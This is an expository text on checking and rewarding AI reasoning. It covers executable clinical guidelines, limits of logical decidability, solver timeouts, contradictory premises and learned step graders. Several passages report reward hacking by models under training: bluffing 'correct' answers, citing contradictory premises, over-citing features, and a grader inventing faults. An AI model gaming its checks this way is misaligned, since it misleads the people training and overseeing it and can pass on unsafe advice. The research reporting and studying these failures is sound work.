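Once a guideline exists as code, a program can apply it directly. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes MedDEx, a system that does this without any training. A language model reads the patient's record and fills in a fixed list of facts. A program computes derived values, such as cancer stage, and follows the guideline to a treatment category. The language model then writes a plan within that category.

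Lu and colleagues gave the program and a language model the same facts and the correct stage for a set of lung cancer cases. The program's category matched the one implied by the clinician's actual plan in 79.9% of cases. The language model matched it in 59.5% with the best prompt and 58.3% when asked to reason step by step. For cancers that had spread, the program reached 86.8%, while the language model's best result was 52.1%.

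The program needs accurate facts, however. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-7B, the full system chose the right category in 67.0% of cases. This fell to 24.7% when the program had to work from a free-text summary and the language model's own estimate of the stage. Lu and colleagues tested only small models, and a stronger one would probably read the records more accurately.

The case for training a model to apply guidelines is limited. A program with the right rule and facts will follow the rule every time, whereas MedGuideX chose the wrong action in nearly a third of the held-out cases even when given the guideline. Training is more useful for work the program can't do, such as interpreting a record or suggesting a diagnosis when nobody has coded a suitable rule.

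### Errors in the rules

Both approaches depend on the code matching the guideline. Shen and colleagues reran their functions on all the training questions and reproduced every stored answer, but a mistranslated rule would also pass this test.

One such mistake is in a rule about collecting urine from children. The guideline calls for a catheter if a reliable clean sample isn't possible without one. The function can recommend both methods at once because it doesn't give this exception priority over the general rule. Correcting the mistake changes a reference answer in four of the rule's six counterfactual questions. This was a targeted check, so it doesn't indicate how common such mistakes are.

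Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, used Claude Opus 4.5 to translate NICE guidance on pancreatic and lung cancer into 96 logical rules. Three clinicians compared each rule with the original guidance and found that most were correct. The most common error was omitting a detail, such as the word "urgent", and invented content was rare. The researchers then ran the pancreatic cancer rules on 20 fictional patients. The rules scored 82.5% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and unnecessary recommendations. Some of the errors in this test may have come from the language model that turned the patient descriptions into facts.

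If a guideline calls for an "urgent CT scan" but the rule specifies only a "CT scan", the reference answer omits the urgency. A policy rewarded for matching that answer could learn to leave out urgency everywhere.

### Patients and changes that the rules don't cover

Even an accurate rule can give bad advice for a patient it wasn't written for. The made-up dosing function returns "full dose" for a nine-year-old with healthy kidneys, because a child is under 65. It also ignores pregnancy and other medicines. Shen and colleagues require every branch of a tree to end in an output, so a function will return an answer for such patients unless its author adds a condition to exclude them. (A Catala program would report a gap if no rule applied.) If the training data included a question about one of these patients, the reward would favour the unsafe answer.

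Guidelines can also conflict. Each MedGuideX function represents one recommendation, and each training question comes from one function, so the model gets no direct practice in resolving conflicts between recommendations, such as when a patient has two diseases whose recommended drugs interact. Shen and colleagues used only US guidelines because recommendations vary between countries and health systems. This removes some contradictions from the training data but also trains the model to treat US practice as correct wherever the patient lives.

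Medical advice changes too, and Bhatt and Zitnik warn that a model trained on guidelines can fluently give outdated recommendations. Shen and colleagues kept the newest document when several covered the same disease or drug and the same group of patients, but an old guideline could remain if the collection had no newer version. The diabetes rule they use as an illustration comes from a 2010 publication, as does the rule about urine samples.

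When a guideline changes, the maintainers of a system like MedDEx can edit the affected rule and test it. Correcting MedGuideX's function would fix future training questions but would not change a model that had already been trained. The model's developers would have to retrain it and check that it no longer gave the old advice.

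## Which kinds of reasoning a checker can decide

A MedGuideX function always returns an answer because it runs through a short, fixed set of branches. A solver or prover must search for a proof or a counterexample, and in some logics the search may never end. How much a checker can decide depends on what the formulas can express.

### From truth tables to arithmetic

Propositional logic joins whole statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if". Each statement is either true or false, so *n* statements have 2ⁿ combinations, and a program can always determine whether a conclusion follows from its premises by trying them all. This may take a long time, since thirty statements have about a billion combinations and 300 have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Solvers rule out large groups of combinations at once, which makes most practical problems manageable, but no known method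 is fast on every problem.

First-order logic adds individuals, relations between them, and the words "every" and "some". Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that every valid first-order inference has a finite proof, so a program that works through all possible proofs will eventually confirm it. But in 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no program can reject every invalid inference without also rejecting some valid ones.

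Suppose that every employee has a supervisor, that anyone who supervises an employee's supervisor also supervises that employee, and that nobody supervises themselves. It doesn't follow that Ann supervises Bob, so a prover would never find a proof. A solver that builds counterexamples one person at a time would never finish either, because no finite office fits these premises. The chain of supervisors would eventually return to someone already in it, and that person would then supervise themselves. A programmer could add a method for this case, but there would always be other cases that the checker couldn't decide.

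Many logic puzzles use only a part of first-order logic in which a checker can always determine, in finite time, whether a conclusion follows. The problem about Hattie's moral courage is one example, because each of its predicates describes one person at a time.

In 1931, Gödel proved that if a system of axioms is consistent, covers the addition and multiplication of whole numbers, and can be listed by a program, then some statements about whole numbers can be neither proved nor refuted from those axioms. Adding one of these statements as an axiom leaves others unsettled. Higher-order logic, which also allows statements about all properties or all sets, has no proof system that can derive all its valid inferences.

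| Formulas | Valid inferences | Invalid inferences |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional | A program can confirm all of them | A program can refute all of them |
| First-order | A program can confirm all of them, given time | Some searches never end |
| Higher-order | Any given proof system misses some | Some searches never end |

Lean's language is expressive enough for these limits to apply. AlphaProof tries both to prove and to disprove each statement, but neither attempt can succeed for some statements, such as the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the possible sizes of infinite sets. School word problems are much less likely to run into these limits, because most involve only adding and comparing unknown quantities, and there are procedures that settle every question of that kind.

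### Checking a proof and finding one

Checking a finished proof is easier than finding one because the checker doesn't have to search. Lean's kernel checks each part of the proof against fixed rules, and since the proof is finite, the check ends, though a single line can require a long calculation. The kernel could check even a very long proof of the Riemann hypothesis if someone found one and wrote it in Lean.

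A trainer can choose how much searching to leave to the checker. In PRoSFI and PROOF-R1, the solver does a short search at each step. With a complete formal proof, the checker doesn't have to search, but the model has to write much more.

### What to do with "unknown"

When a solver returns "unknown" or times out, the step may be valid or invalid. Kim and Yun still counted timeouts as failures. Zhang and colleagues' formula for PROOF-R1 treats any result other than "unsat" as a failure, so an unresolved step scores 0.1, the same as a step with a known counterexample.

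*Sequent-Prover* keeps a separate status for unknown results, timeouts and programs that Z3 can't read, so a trainer can send unresolved steps to another checker. *LLM2Cert* (2026) does this for mathematical certificates proposed by a language model. Each solver has 30 seconds per claim. If a solver finds a counterexample, the model has to propose another certificate. If the solver times out, or shows only that a slightly weakened version of the counterexample query can be satisfied, a second program tries to prove the original claim in Lean.

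The checker will still leave some steps unresolved, and these should stay out of the store of accepted facts. Giving them no step score is fairer than penalising them as errors, but the trainer should track how often they occur because a policy could learn to produce them to avoid penalties, as it could with steps that can't be translated.

A solver's "unknown" also differs from the answer "the premises don't settle this", because failing to find a proof doesn't show that none exists. VeriLogic (Chen et al.) therefore gives the argument for "Unknown" no proof reward. It instead rewards the argument for agreeing with the answer key and with the rest of the response.

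Without an answer key, rewarding a verdict that nobody can check is risky. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied this in *Honesty Is a Race*, using small models that judged whether a program was correct. The model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which software can confirm. It could also answer "correct", which was rewarded without a check. Suppose the reward is *r* for an accepted counterexample and *b* for the answer "correct", and the model's counterexamples succeed with probability *p*. On a buggy program, the expected reward is *pr* for trying to find the bug and *b* for falsely answering "correct".

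One model's counterexamples succeeded 73.5% of the time before training, so if *r* were 1 and *b* were 0.8, bluffing would earn it more reward on average than looking for the bug. Across experiments with programs, logic problems and school mathematics, no run with *pr* above *b* ended with the model bluffing almost always. But a large reward for finding bugs also led models to misjudge correct programs. When *pr* was three times *b*, two models called only 45% and 52% of the correct programs correct. Most of these results come from one or two runs per setting.

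Bottman and Oblomkov also used a simple rule language in which a certificate can show either that a fact follows from the rules or that it doesn't. A proof shows that a fact follows, and a complete list of the facts that follow shows that any other fact doesn't. When training rewarded only valid certificates, the models stayed at least 90% honest throughout. First-order logic has no general certificate for "this doesn't follow", so a trainer can't always use this method.

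### False and contradictory premises

A valid inference can start from a false premise. "Every metal sinks in water, and lithium is a metal, so lithium sinks in water" passes the solver test, although lithium floats. This doesn't matter in a logic puzzle, where the premises are true by stipulation, but in a tax case or a diagnosis, somebody has to check whether the premises are true.

Contradictory premises are a problem for a checker because any conclusion follows from them. Suppose a verifier has accepted both "the door is locked" and "the door is not locked", and the language model cites them to conclude that the moon is made of cheese. The solver searches for a case in which both premises are true and the conclusion is false. No such case exists, because the door can't be both locked and not locked, so the solver returns unsat and the step passes.

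Checking smaller steps doesn't help, since each step in this proof is valid:

1. The door is locked. (premise)
2. The door is locked or the moon is cheese. (from 1)
3. The door is not locked. (premise)
4. The moon is cheese. (from 2 and 3)

Contradictory premises do less damage if the solver receives only the formulas that a step cites. A step that cites "the door is locked" and "if the door is locked, the alarm is on" is still checked properly. But a policy trained on the verdicts could learn to cite the contradictory pair whenever it needed to justify a conclusion.

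Contradictory premises entail every claim, so *Sequent-Prover* first uses Z3 to check whether the premises can all be true together. If they can't, it counts no claim as entailed. A solver can often identify a small group of premises that contradict each other, but someone still has to decide which to reject.

Testing whether the premises are consistent takes little compute when they are fixed. Ten steps need ten entailment queries and only one consistency query, because conclusions that follow from consistent premises can't introduce a contradiction. If each step can add an assumption, as in LogicReward, the trainer has to test consistency again after each addition, which can raise the total to 21 queries. The later consistency queries are also large, because a contradiction may involve formulas that no single step cites.

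In first-order logic, the consistency test can also fail to finish. A contradiction always has a proof if the premises are inconsistent, but no program can confirm consistency in every case where they are consistent. The premises about the office with endless supervisors are consistent, but a solver could search forever without confirming that they are.

### Good arguments that an entailment test rejects

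Much good reasoning makes a conclusion likely or reasonable without guaranteeing it. A solver rejects such arguments because a counterexample exists, however far-fetched.

| Argument | A counterexample | A premise that makes it pass |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 bolts tested from a large batch held, so the whole batch is good | An untested bolt is cracked | If 500 tested bolts hold, the whole batch is good |
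| The street is wet, and rain wets streets, so it rained | A cleaning lorry sprayed the street | The street is wet only if it rained |
| Maya has promised to meet a friend but finds an injured cyclist, so she should stop to help | The promise matters more | Helping matters more than this promise |
| Ravi tested positive for a disease, but most people who test positive are healthy, so Ravi is probably healthy | Ravi has symptoms that make the disease likely | Ravi's chance is the same as that of others who test positive |

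In every row, the added premise contains the judgement that the argument was supposed to make. The solver can confirm that the conclusion follows from that premise, but not that the premise is justified.

A checker can test whether a generalisation fits the known examples. In Helff and colleagues' definition of inductive logic programming, a proposed rule and background knowledge must together entail all the positive examples and be consistent with the negative ones. A list of the known examples can also pass this test, as in the train problems described earlier, so passing does not show that a rule generalises.

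An explanation can also pass the check if it argues by elimination. If only rain or a cleaning lorry could have wet the street, and no lorry came, then it rained. This inference is valid, but its first premise is true only if it lists every possible cause. If a burst pipe could also have wet the street, the premise is false, though the inference is still valid.

### Logics for probability, exceptions and time

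Other formal systems can represent more of these arguments, but they need more input. Probabilistic logic assigns probabilities to statements and calculates what follows from them. Suppose Ravi tests positive for a disease that 1% of people have, and the test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 9% of healthy people. Of 10,000 people, 90 with the disease and 891 without it would test positive. Ravi's chance of having the disease is then 90 in 981, or about 9%.

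A program can check this calculation exactly, but not whether 1% is the right figure for someone like Ravi. If he belonged to a group in which 20% had the disease, the same test result would mean about a 71% chance that he has it.

Drawing a conclusion about the whole batch requires assuming that the tested bolts were chosen at random. If 1% of a very large batch were faulty, 500 randomly chosen bolts would all hold only about 0.7% of the time, so the test is good evidence against that fault rate. The calculation would be useless if the factory had chosen which bolts to test. To state the probability that the batch is good, the program would also need an estimate of how common bad batches are.

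Defeasible logic handles rules that hold unless something overrides them. It could represent Maya's case with a rule to keep promises, a rule to help injured people, and a ranking that puts the second above the first. The program can then derive that Maya should stop, but somebody has to supply the ranking and the exceptions. (Catala uses the same idea for statutes.)

A checker for defeasible reasoning would also need a way to withdraw conclusions. In ordinary logic, a new premise never invalidates an earlier proof, so PROOF-R1 can keep every conclusion it has accepted. In defeasible logic, "Maya should meet her friend" may be a correct conclusion until the cyclist appears. The checker would then have to remove it, along with everything that depended on it.

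Temporal logic can remove some apparent contradictions. "The door was locked at nine" and "the door was not locked at ten" are compatible, but a translation that dropped the times would make them contradict each other. The program needs a time or an order for each fact, and a rule for what holds between one fact and the next. To infer that the door was still locked at half past nine, it might use the defeasible rule that a locked door stays locked unless someone unlocks it.

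If the policy supplies the probabilities, rankings or times, it can output values that lead to a predetermined answer, and the checker would still confirm the calculation.

### Training a grader on a prover's verdicts

A prover can provide examples for training a model to check arguments that the prover can't parse. *Training Step-Level Reasoning Verifiers with Formal Verification Tools* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called FoVer, in which Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B solved formal logic problems and Z3 labeled each step. The models also solved arithmetic word problems in English. A larger model translated those solutions for Isabelle, which checked each step assuming the other steps were right.

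Each model then trained on 40,000 of its own steps, half of them wrong, to label each step "correct" or "incorrect". A step's score is the probability the model gives to "correct", and a solution's score is its lowest step score.

Kamoi and colleagues tested these graders on ordinary text in two ways. In the first test, the grader chose among five solutions to each problem from 12 benchmarks. In the second, it had to tell correct steps from incorrect ones in mathematics solutions labelled by people. The second figure is the percentage chance that a correct step scored higher than an incorrect one.

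| Grader | Llama: accuracy of chosen answers | Llama: telling steps apart | Qwen: accuracy of chosen answers | Qwen: telling steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 53.6% | 50 | 60.8% | 50 |
| Untrained model | 55.9% | 66.5 | 61.6% | 75.6 |
| Trained on prover labels | 58.8% | 75.9 | 63.3% | 87.6 |
| Best grader trained on other labels | 58.5% | 75.6 | 62.8% | 95.3 |

Training on formal steps clearly carried over to English, though it improved the chosen answers only slightly. In one example, a solution to a philosophy question included the inference that if murder is always wrong, nobody should prevent it. The Llama model scored this step 0.99 before training and 0.47 after. But on ANLI, a set of questions about whether one text follows from another, both trained graders did slightly worse than random selection at choosing answers.

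In the published version, *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2026), Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues again report gains on tasks very different from the training problems. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) similarly found that adding about a million steps from formal planning problems to existing training data improved graders both in mathematics and outside it.

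These graders lose Z3's guarantee of soundness, which means that when Z3 passes a step in the training data, the conclusion follows from the formulas it received. A grader only predicts whether an English sentence is correct, and its error rate on one kind of text may not hold for another. It also gives no counterexample when it rejects a step. Kamoi and colleagues didn't use their graders as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a policy could learn to write the kinds of bad step that a grader accepts. They also left out logic proofs that make a temporary assumption, such as proofs by contradiction.

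Rewards from a learned grader can train a strong prover. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) used such a grader to reward proofs written in ordinary language. Mathematicians first scored sample proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor faults) or 0 (seriously wrong), and the grader learned to match their scores. But the grader could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the faults it listed, so the researchers trained a second model to check whether those faults existed. This raised the average quality of the grader's reports, as rated by the second model, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scores less accurate.

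The prover also has to assess its own work. The proof's score makes up 76% of its reward, and the accuracy and quality of the self-assessment make up the rest. A worthless proof can therefore earn 0.24 if the prover assesses it honestly, but nothing if the prover declares it perfect.

The resulting model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Human experts marked the proofs. For each problem, the model revised its proofs until one passed 64 separate checks or it reached a limit. If each check had an independent 10% chance of detecting an error, all 64 would miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But the same model runs every check, so they could all miss the same error.

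Grading such proofs remains difficult. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in solutions to problems from the 2025 US Olympiad and had people and 20 language models mark them out of 7. Two human graders gave exactly the same mark to only 58% of the 48 solutions. Their agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and no model agreed with the human marks that well.

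A rule-based checker can still do more harm than one that uses a language model if it measures the wrong thing. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, a model had to explain which features of a request had led a security policy to allow or block it. One checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to guarantee the decision, much as an entailment test does. Extra features never make that test fail, so the model learned to cite almost everything. Its reward reached 0.940 while its true score, which also penalized irrelevant features, fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with a checker that included a language model did not cause this drop, but the language model only identified which features the explanation cited, and a program still calculated the score.
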